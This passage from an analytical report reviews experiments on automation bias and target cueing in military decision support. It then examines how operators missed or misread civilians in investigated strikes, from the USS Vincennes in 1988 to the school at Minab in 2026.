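Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied what happens when a marker indicates the wrong object. Fifty-six students wearing headsets studied a picture of one of 48 toy-brick objects, then searched a room for it. Sometimes an arrow pointed to the object, and sometimes the headset displayed a map of the room or kept the picture in view. For half of the students, the aid indicated a lookalike on 17 per cent of trials.

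With the arrow, accuracy was 89 per cent when the aid was right and 13 per cent when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80 to 43 per cent. The arrow was the most helpful aid when correct, but among the most damaging when wrong. Warden and colleagues argue that the picture encouraged a careful comparison, whereas people following an arrow had to rely on memory. The experiment did not test whether people missed other objects nearby, so it is more relevant to misidentification than to tunnelling. The results do suggest that a persuasive marker can make people examine the marked object less carefully.

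Warden's dissertation reports three further experiments on whether people miss an unmarked object near a marked one. Participants searched natural scenes for an ordinary object, such as a rock or a piece of metal, usually with the help of a marker. On 17 per cent of trials the scene also contained an explosive device, which the system never marked. Participants knew that the explosive took priority, but they were also told to find the ordinary object on those trials. They could report both objects, whereas in the 1998 study reporting one ruled out reporting the other.

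The first experiment used a very wide desktop screen. It is the closest of the three to a direct comparison with the 1998 result:

| | Yeh and colleagues | Warden, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16, half of them Army personnel | 46 students |
| Trials with the rare object | 10% | 17% |
| Objects people could report per trial | One | Both |
| Missed the rare object, ordinary target unmarked | 28% | 43% |
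| Missed the rare object, ordinary target marked | 47% | 48% |

Marking the ordinary object raised misses of the explosive by about four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Neither of the other two experiments, one with a headset and one in which people moved along a path in virtual reality, showed a significant effect. When Warden pooled all three, people missed somewhat more explosives when the other object had a marker, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from one percentage point fewer misses to ten more. An effect as large as the 19 points found in 1998 is therefore unlikely in these tasks, but a smaller one is quite possible.

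The race model would predict this smaller gap once people can report both objects, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the gap does not prove the model. Warden's participants could still move on too early after finding the ordinary object. Her analysis also combined blocks with perfect markers and blocks in which 17 per cent of markers were wrong, and the wrong markers may have weakened any tunnelling. The comparison also rests on little data. In the first experiment, each person saw the explosive without a marker on the other object only twice, so the 43 per cent comes from 92 trials. Warden warns that there were too few such trials to detect a modest effect.

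Stronger guidance may do more harm, though the evidence is weak. In the first experiment, the most effective marker was a line from the centre of the screen to the ordinary object. People appeared to miss more explosives with this line than with no marker, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The headset experiment gave no sign that the line was worse than other markers. Showing two markers at once, such as a map and an arrow, did not lead to more misses than showing one.

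In all these results, an object's rarity mattered more than the marker next to it. In Warden's first experiment, people missed about 46 per cent of explosives but only 10 per cent of ordinary objects. In the headset experiment, they missed 64.5 per cent of explosives, perhaps partly because the headset showed only 43 degrees of a 158-degree-wide scene, so some explosives were out of view until people turned their heads.

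### Soldiers, a checkpoint and civilians in windows

All of these experiments used a weapon or bomb as the neglected object. The Army's 2022 study used civilians, which makes it the closest test of this section's question. The researchers analysed results from 40 male active-duty soldiers who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. On each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them, taking roughly 16 to 22 seconds to reach a red line. The soldiers had to judge from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, then either shoot him or let him pass. About ten civilians were usually in view, walking about at the sides.

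The soldiers also had to report any civilian who appeared in the windows of nearby buildings. They completed one block of trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, one with a soft yellow glow around him, and one with no marking. Headset sensors tracked their eyes.

Participants reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in windows, on average within 1.3 seconds. Marking the approaching figure made no overall difference to how many civilians they reported or how quickly. On its face, this is good evidence that marking a target with a box need not make soldiers miss nearby civilians.

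However, the task made the civilians easy to notice. They could appear in only four windows, all within 31 degrees of the centre of view, and they kept moving. Most importantly, a civilian appeared on about 80 per cent of trials, which the researchers acknowledge may have turned an unpredictable event into a routine second task. Noticing civilians would be a very different task for a crew who see a pedestrian in one strike out of fifty.

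It is also doubtful that the markers guided attention much. Soldiers did not look at the approaching figure any sooner when he had a box or glow around him, probably because he always emerged from one of four places and was easy to find anyway. If a marker does not draw attention to the target, there is little reason to expect it to draw attention away from a window.

The software's mistakes may have further weakened the markers' effect. To imitate current technology, the researchers gave each walking civilian a one-in-three chance of being marked by mistake, so three or four marked civilians were usually in view. They suggest that this may have reduced trust in the markers, which would fit Yeh and Wickens's finding that less reliable markers cause less tunnelling. The Army result may therefore apply less to software that operators have learned to trust than to software that often marks the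 wrong people.

Eye tracking showed that soldiers looked directly at the civilian in the window 58 per cent of the time. When they did, they reported the person 98 per cent of the time, so looking at a civilian without noticing the person was rare in this task. When they did not look directly, they still reported the person 72 per cent of the time, using the edges of their vision. About nine in ten of the misses must therefore have involved a civilian they never looked at directly.

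Even here, some misses may reflect a search that ended early. The trial stopped as soon as the soldier classified the approaching figure, so the soldier may not have had time to report a civilian who appeared just before that.

### Boxes and soft highlights

A soft highlight is meant to help people find a target without the hard edges and strong contrast of a box. In experiments by Kneusel and Mozer, which the Army study cites, people searching still images did better with soft highlighting than with hard highlighting. The Army researchers tested whether soft highlighting would also work in a moving scene, and it produced their only sign of harm to civilians.

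Half of the civilians appeared in a window after a random delay, wherever the soldier was looking. For the other half, the software also waited until the soldier's eyes were on the approaching figure. With the soft highlight, soldiers missed 10 per cent of the first group and 19 per cent of the second. The gap was smaller with a box or with no marking, and was not statistically significant.

Tunnelling would produce this pattern, because the civilians most likely to go unreported were those who appeared while the soldier was occupied with the target. But the evidence is weak. The difference between the displays was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers, who call the result tentative, tested many combinations of conditions, so it may be due to chance. The other eye-tracking evidence also fits poorly, since soldiers spent more time looking at the surroundings,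 such as roads and buildings, with the soft highlight than with a box or no marking.

The quality of the graphic may have been the problem. The researchers gave the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and it may have appeared to flicker as the figure moved. Several soldiers complained of eye discomfort, and they rated the task as more frustrating with the glow than with no marking. A smoother highlight might do better, but on this evidence an armed force has no good reason to replace boxes with soft highlights to protect bystanders.

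Soldiers made more serious errors about the approaching figure himself. They classified 31 per cent of friendly soldiers as enemies and 15 per cent of enemies as friendly, and marking made no appreciable difference to either rate. The error rates depended on how difficult the researchers made the camouflage. When the pattern mixed friendly and enemy designs almost equally, soldiers were wrong half the time, compared with 6.6 per cent of the time when it was purely one design. They mistook friends for enemies more often than the reverse when the patterns were mixed, but less often when they were pure.

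Those errors are misidentification rather than tunnelling. The soldiers spent 55 per cent of their viewing time on the approaching figure, so they almost certainly noticed him. The box and the glow did not show which side he was on.

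## Does a person who approves a machine's target still check it?

The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint had to decide for themselves who was an enemy, whereas someone using an AI decision-support system starts from the machine's proposal. In experiments, people have usually followed worthless advice about killing, but they have also ignored correct advice. Their response seems to depend on whether they can see the evidence themselves, how much other work they have, and whether they find out about the machine's mistakes. Most of these experiments measure how well people check the target, and provide little evidence about whether they look for anyone near it.

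### From searching to supervising

Engineers call the approver's job supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer runs the task. Someone searching a street may notice a pedestrian by accident, but a supervisor may have only a list of targets on the screen and must then decide to open the video to see the street.

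Supervision takes attention even when the computer does all the manual work. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators oversaw Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came slowly or quickly.

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system typically used its automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch. In March 2003, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and its operators shot the aircraft down, killing both people on board. Coco (2023) writes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the machine, but trusted it, partly because of poor training. Coco cites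 an earlier paper on time-critical decision aids in which Mary Cummings treats the case as an example of automation bias.

Operators may follow a machine's advice because they have no time to check it, not because they trust it too much. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds too short to sort out false radar tracks or to find out by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

### Two kinds of error

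Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully than they should because they assume it is working. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. Coco, who draws on the review, reports that both affect experts as well as novices and are more common when people have manual tasks to do while they monitor a machine. Their attention then goes to the manual tasks, which would not get done otherwise.

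*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues for the Australian Army, instead attributes automation bias to a kind of laziness, in which the mind saves effort where it can. The difference matters in practice because a commander can tell operators who are saving effort to try harder, but may have to take some tasks away from operators whose tasks compete for their attention.

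Researchers distinguish two errors that can follow. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose the truck in the village belongs to a farmer, but the software scores him as a fighter and the operator agrees. This error of commission leads to misidentification. An operator who takes the absence of a box to mean that nobody is near the truck, and so misses the pedestrian, makes an error of omission.

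Software designed to find trucks has not malfunctioned when it leaves a pedestrian unmarked, although discussions of omission errors usually assume that the machine should have raised an alert and failed to. Making the software more accurate at finding trucks would not help the pedestrian, and a test of that accuracy would not count the omission as a mistake.

### Tank gunners and civilians

Two US Army experiments tested how well operators spot people whom the software is not designed to mark. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), 24 students each played a tank gunner who also had to run a ground robot from a second screen and answer spoken questions. Each 15-minute route had ten enemies and ten civilians. When the recognition system detected an enemy, a belt vibrated on the side where the enemy was and a dot appeared on a small diagram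 of the tank. The system never signalled civilians, whom participants were ordered to look for unaided and report aloud.

Half of the participants used a system that signalled every enemy but gave many false alarms. The other half used one that gave no false alarms but missed most enemies. Both systems were right 60 per cent of the time. The detection rates here are averages over three versions of the robot task.

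| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies the system signalled | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Enemies that participants found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians that participants found | 36% | 49% |

Participants missed more than half the civilians with either system. They found more civilians with the system that missed most enemies, probably because they had to search the scene themselves and so came across civilians. This resembles the earlier finding that people notice more unexpected objects when markers are less reliable.

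However, the difference between the systems is weak evidence. Chen and Terrence report it only for participants who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention. They describe that result as statistically significant, but the value they report, F(1,16) = 3.60, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.08. Every group in the experiment also used a recognition system, so the results cannot show whether either system was worse for civilians than having no system.

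The earlier 2007 experiment did make that comparison, using alerts that were always right. With the alerts, participants found more enemies and did better at their other tasks, but they found fewer civilians. Chen and Terrence suggest that the alerts helped people switch efficiently between screens, so they looked at the gunnery screen less when nothing had alerted them. These gunners could miss a civilian without fixating on a target, because they may have been looking at the robot's screen, confident that a vibration would alert them when they needed to look back.

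Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts this result, and the robot task in the 2008 experiment supports it too. Participants found significantly fewer civilians when they steered the robot by hand than when it drove itself and they only examined its images. But nobody tracked their eyes, and busy participants may have seen civilians without reporting them. The civilians were also scattered along the route and not necessarily close to a target, so the experiments are better evidence that operators neglect a whole scene than that they miss someone next to a target.

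### How much an approver adds

Even an approver who is paying full attention may have little effect on which targets a force attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018) tried to measure that effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. By responsibility they mean the person's causal share in the outcome, which may be far smaller than the legal or moral blame.

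They apply the model to weapons using signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. Every object gives some evidence of being a target. Real targets give stronger evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so any rule for deciding when to attack will produce mistakes. Two quantities describe the decision-maker:

- Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from targets and from other objects, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means less overlap.
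- The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker attacks. It depends on how common targets are and on the costs of attacking the wrong object or letting a target go.

The model assumes that the machine and the person have independent evidence, for example from a radar and a camera, and that the person knows how good the machine is. A rational approver then demands little further evidence when the machine has labelled an object a target, and a great deal when it has not. The person's share is

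responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's decision to attack or not, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the label is known. If the label always predicts the decision, the share is 0. If the label is no help in predicting it, the share is 1.

Suppose a machine with a d′ of 3 and a human approver with a d′ of 1 assess 1,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. The other values come from Douer and Meyer's example, in which attacking a wrong object is two-thirds as bad as letting a target go. The machine labels 203 objects as targets, of which 176 are real and 27 are not. An approver who makes the best possible use of the extra evidence rejects one or two of the 203, which on average prevents only one of the 27 mistaken attacks. The approver's share of responsibility is about 2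 per cent.

It makes sense for the approver in this example, who is neither lazy nor biased, to give way to the machine in nearly every disagreement. Working alone, that person would attack 55 wrong objects and find only 63 of the 200 targets. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a person in the loop does not ensure that the person has a meaningful influence.

How bad an approver considers a mistaken attack can matter more than how well the approver sees. If the approver considers one ten times as bad as the machine's designers do, then in the same calculation the approver rejects 75 of the 203 proposals. This prevents 19 of the 27 mistaken attacks but also lets 56 real targets go, and the approver's share rises to about 35 per cent. An approver who sees poorly can therefore still protect people if the force accepts the loss of many real targets.

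Every object in the model is either a target or something that resembles one, so the calculations leave out bystanders. If the machine correctly labels a truck as a target while a pedestrian is walking past it, the attack counts as a success in the model.

The approver added almost nothing to the check on the truck, but the same formula gives a very different result for the pedestrian. X is now the approver's judgement about whether a civilian is near the truck. If the software only classifies trucks, and civilians are equally common around trucks with either label, then the label does not help predict that judgement. H(X|Y) equals H(X), so the approver's share is 100 per cent. The approver is then the only check for civilians at this stage.

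An operator may make both checks on the same screen within the same few seconds. An operator who has learned, correctly, that examining the truck again is nearly pointless could easily stop examining the picture at all. The model does not predict this, because it leaves out attention and time, but the gunner experiments suggest the risk is real.

Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at estimating the likelihood of harm to civilians as well. If so, the approver would also contribute less to that check, perhaps for good reason. But a machine's accuracy in identifying trucks is no evidence that it can estimate harm to civilians, so a force would have to test the two abilities separately.

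### Following bad advice about killing

Deferring to the machine is sensible in the ResQu example because the machine is good and the approver knows it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people also defer to worthless advice. Participants played a drone operator and read a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

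A robot then gave its opinion, which agreed or disagreed with the participant at random. The participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment once in a laboratory and once online.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
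| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online version, participants changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were somewhat less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which gave civilians a little protection.

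These figures probably overstate how readily people defer when they can check. Participants could no longer see the image with its symbol, and they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100. They never learned whether an answer was right, so they had no good way to discover that the advice was random. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though they had no evidence for this. If it had been better, changing their answers would often have been reasonable.

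Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. The task is closest to the job of an analyst who approves a name from a file and cannot examine the phone records behind the score. It is less like the job of an operator watching live video, who can look at the target again.

### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined whether knowing about AI makes people better at judging its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants answered within seven or ten seconds, received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

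In a survey of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and those with the most judged it better. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds among soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could make operators check it less. However, only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey included very few people who knew the subject well.

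Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice about half as often, at a rate of 6.5 per cent against 11.6 per cent for the public. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the same ordering.)

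The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The level of testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human analyst made no significant difference to either group, so the experiment offers little sign that people in these groups defer more to machines than to human analysts.

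Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice round, they were right 77 per cent of the time. The public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The ResQu model likewise predicts that more capable people will rely less on a machine, whatever they know about AI.

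The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. Cadets are not serving officers, and a voluntary survey taken for a little course credit creates none of the pressure of an operations room.

Kahn and colleagues also warn against the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose computer system, by their account, correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian. This is compatible with Puscas's criticism of the display, since a crew can disregard correct information that the display presents badly.

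### Labels that made no difference

The Australian experiments gave people a clear view of the person they might shoot. At the University of New South Wales in Canberra, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 54 military cadets play the operator of a remote-controlled gun, protecting teammates on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared. In one scene the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The cadets had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had text labels that imitated the output of recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

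The labels had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

In the rifle scene, many cadets wrongly shot a person holding an unusually shaped camera. In the researchers' statistical model, cadets had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly about a wrongly labelled stranger in military clothing when he carried a rifle, but only a 32 per cent chance when he carried the camera. In the blurred footage, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, but this is hard to reconcile with their estimates for the camera.

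Holbrook's participants changed correct answers because of a machine, whereas some of these cadets shot a harmless person they might have spared had they followed a correct label. The cadets were highly confident even when they were wrong.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The Australian cadets could see the stranger throughout the clip and could notice when a label was wrong. The design included as many wrong labels as correct ones, and many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. According to a review by Wickens and Dixon that Chen and Terrence cite, operators often ignore alerts that are right less than about 70 per cent of the time. The experiments may therefore show only that people ignore a bad system when they can see for themselves.

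The second round was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the blurred rifle scene, the model estimated that cadets decided correctly 87 per cent of the time with a wrong label, 90 per cent with a correct one and 70 per cent with none. Even the 17-point gap between a wrong label and no label was not statistically significant. The clips gave cadets plenty of time and only one stranger to judge. The experiments did not test whether a label on one person makes operators overlook another.

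Participants' accounts tend to suggest that people resist machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI and human advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may defer without realising it, so their explanations are weaker evidence than their decisions.

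### Feeling less responsible

Machine advice may also change how people feel about a decision. Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. A grid on the screen showed allied soldiers and, on most trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies, with a probability that fell from 50 to 10 per cent as their distance from the enemy grew.

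With 20 allies at a 20 per cent risk, for example, an attack would kill four on average, fewer than five. At a 30 per cent risk, it would kill six. In one block of trials, the computer only helped the cadets judge distances. In another, it also showed the level of risk, and in a third it instead recommended whether to attack.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their own responsibility at an average of 84 with the basic help, 72 with the risk display and 59 with the recommendation. The proportion of attacks did not change significantly. Cadets chose the option with the lower expected loss slightly more often with the recommendation (95.8 per cent of the time) than with the risk display (92.6 per cent). Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of control indirectly, by how long the delay between an action and its effect seemed to last. The level of machine help did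 not significantly affect this measure.

In this experiment, people felt less responsible but did not make worse decisions. That may be because the screen showed every ally at risk, and the computer's recommendation allowed for their possible deaths. Users of a targeting system that doesn't account for bystanders would not have this help, and if they feel less responsible, they may be less inclined to look for what the system left out. The experiment did not test this, because the display included everyone at risk.

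### When nobody knows who the bystander is

An operator may notice a figure near the truck but never look long enough to tell who it is. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, studied how people judge a strike in that situation. They recruited 2,204 people across a series of studies. In the first, 464 American adults read about a US pilot who could fire a missile at a farmhouse in Iraq, which would kill the two people inside. One was a fighter from the armed group Islamic State, known for making chemical weapons. The researchers varied what participants learned about the other.

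| The second person | Share who said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Another Islamic State soldier | 77.9% |
| Nobody knows | 58.5% |
| A civilian farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| An innocent civilian farmer | 24.2% |

More than twice as many people endorsed the strike when the bystander was unidentified as when he was an innocent civilian. Participants also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than any of the civilians, including a supporter of Islamic State. A 2020 repeat with 271 Americans produced a similar pattern. British participants in a later study were less willing to endorse bombing. Danielson and colleagues attribute this to weaker support for total war, the view that an enemy nation's civilians are legitimate targets.

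Some participants may have judged that anyone in a farmhouse with a chemical-weapons maker was probably an enemy too. If support for the strike rises in proportion to the chance that the bystander is a soldier, people who put that chance at about 64 per cent would show the 58.5 per cent support observed. That might be a defensible guess about someone in the farmhouse, but it would be a poor one about a pedestrian on a village road.

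Inattention can therefore remove a reason to hold fire in two ways. An operator who never notices the pedestrian cannot consider sparing them. An operator who notices a figure but returns to the truck without identifying it may give that person less weight than a known civilian. In the American study, the difference between an unidentified person and an innocent civilian was 34 percentage points. The operator can establish that the person is a civilian only by looking longer or getting information from someone else.

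The figures come from members of the public who read a story and were not authorising a real strike. Military operators have legal training and rules of engagement, which might make them more careful about people they cannot identify. The story also told participants that the second person was there and would die. An operator under time pressure may only glimpse a shape at the edge of the screen, which is easier to dismiss.

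## What have investigated strikes shown about what operators noticed?

In the strikes with the fullest public records, the attackers almost always noticed the people or the building they hit, but were wrong about what they had noticed. Investigators or journalists have reconstructed these six cases in some detail:

| Strike | Deaths | What the attackers believed | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
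| USS *Vincennes*, Persian Gulf, 1988 | 290 | A fighter jet diving towards the ship | An airliner, climbing |
| Convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010 | Up to 23 | Taliban fighters | Civilian travellers |
| Gaza beach, 2014 | 4 | Hamas operatives | Boys aged 10 and 11 |
| Vehicle near Barisha, Syria, 2019 | 2 | Presumably an enemy vehicle | Farm workers going home, according to the survivor |
| Car in Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | 10 | A car bomb | An aid worker's car in the courtyard of a home |
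| School at Minab, Iran, 2026 | At least 157 | Part of a Revolutionary Guard base | A primary school |

### Seen and misread

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but operators told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, although one officer had called out that it might be a commercial flight.

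Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, suspected that stress and "task fixation" had caused the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew were watching the aircraft closely and the machine had the correct data, but in Wickens's terms they tunnelled on a hypothesis.

In the Uruzgan strike, the drone supplied only video. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed two SUVs and a pickup truck for several hours on behalf of a US special forces team nearby. Video analysts in Florida reported children among the passengers. In transcripts obtained by the Los Angeles Times, the crew disputed this, and later messages referred to adolescents. When the travellers stopped to pray, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then attacked the convoy.

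Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US military, blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting". He also found that command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The analysts had noticed the children, but the crew discounted their report, so this was misidentification rather than a failure to see the children.

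An attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 also went ahead despite doubts. Krebs (2023) uses the military investigations to describe what happened in *Above the law*, a study of four mistaken strikes by US and Israeli forces. An American gunship had coordinates for a building from which the Taliban were firing, but evasive flying had degraded its targeting system, and the camera pointed at an empty field. The crew searched for a large building nearby and found a compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital, run by Doctors Without Borders.

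The navigator questioned the mismatch. The sensor operator tried the original coordinates again and this time saw the correct building, which reminded him of a prison. The crew then asked for a description of the target and were told that it had an arch-shaped gate. They found a covered gateway at the hospital, discussed whether it counted as an arch, and decided that the hospital was the target, giving the vague description more weight than the coordinates. The attack killed 42 staff and patients.

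### Bystanders at the edge of the picture

The Gaza beach strike is closer to the village scene, because some of the injured children may not have been in the image. On 16 July 2014, Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas operatives would gather at a compound in Gaza harbour, where a strike had hit a container the day before. Drone operators saw figures run towards the container and identified them as Hamas operatives. The first missile killed one boy. The others fled, and a second missile killed three of them on the public beach outside the compound.

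The operators were looking directly at these boys. One intelligence officer later insisted that children and men run differently, and described "a feeling" that the missiles had hit adults. Israel's attorney general accepted that an observer on the ground could easily see they were children, but held that the legal test was how things looked to the person who approved the attack, who had only the aerial picture. The state argued that its forces could not have recognised them as children from that picture, in which case closer attention to the boys would not have saved them.

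The operators might have learned more by looking elsewhere. The forces believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone except Hamas out of the compound, but Krebs found that they had not used the drone to check. Four other children were injured, although the drone team had identified only three or four figures in total. Krebs suggests that zooming in on the suspects may have kept the operators from seeing other children playing nearby. If so, the operators missed those children because their field of view was narrow, and it was narrow because they were focused on the suspects.

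Between the first and second missiles, the operators said over the radio that they were unsure where the compound ended and that they worried firing at the beach would put civilians at greater risk. Krebs found no sign in the court papers that anyone answered.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 followed eight hours of surveillance by three or four drones. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed many people, and US forces had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch would attack again using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. A white Corolla then stopped at a suspected Islamic State compound. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Analysts mistook his winding route for evasion and the water containers he loaded for explosives. When someone closed the gate behind him at his last stop, the analysts thought it was preparation for the attack. The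 missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

US investigators attributed the misidentification of the car to "execution errors" and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. As for the people around the car, analysts told the investigators that trees and an overhang had blocked part of the view and that poor video quality had made it hard to identify civilians. One analyst eventually saw movement from the house but "did not have time to react". Most of the bystanders may therefore not have been visible on the video, although attention to the car may also have made that analyst slower to notice the movement.

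The strongest sign of tunnelling on a task comes from the last stage. After commanders approved the strike, a report arrived that the attacker would wait until the next day, so there was time to check. According to Krebs, those involved went ahead because they did not want to lose sight of the car. The rule on keeping an unbroken chain of custody may have contributed.

### A vehicle that software noticed

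On the night of the October 2019 raid at Barisha that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, software directed attention to people who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Most US surveillance was aimed at his compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to recognise people and vehicles in images, detected a vehicle that people had missed about 300 metres from the raid. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle.

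The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

Experiments on target cueing tested whether marking a target makes people overlook a bystander beside it. If Barakat is right, the software in this case marked the bystanders. Everyone's focus on the compound had protected the three men, because nobody had a reason to shoot at a vehicle they had not noticed. Software that helps a force see more of a scene may put civilians in more danger if the people reading its output are looking only for enemies.

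By Barakat's account, the deaths resulted from misidentification, but it is harder to say whether automation bias contributed. The answer depends on how the software labelled the vehicle, how long anyone examined it and whether the commander had other reasons for suspicion. A vehicle approaching a raid may look threatening whether software or a person detects it.

### The school at Minab

The attack on the school at Minab may have involved no live picture. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly to coordinates set long before launch, hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 or more.

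The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a wall had separated the two for about a decade. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) described the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to those findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which was running the war.

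Up-to-date information about the school was available. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a colourful website and had been online for years. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

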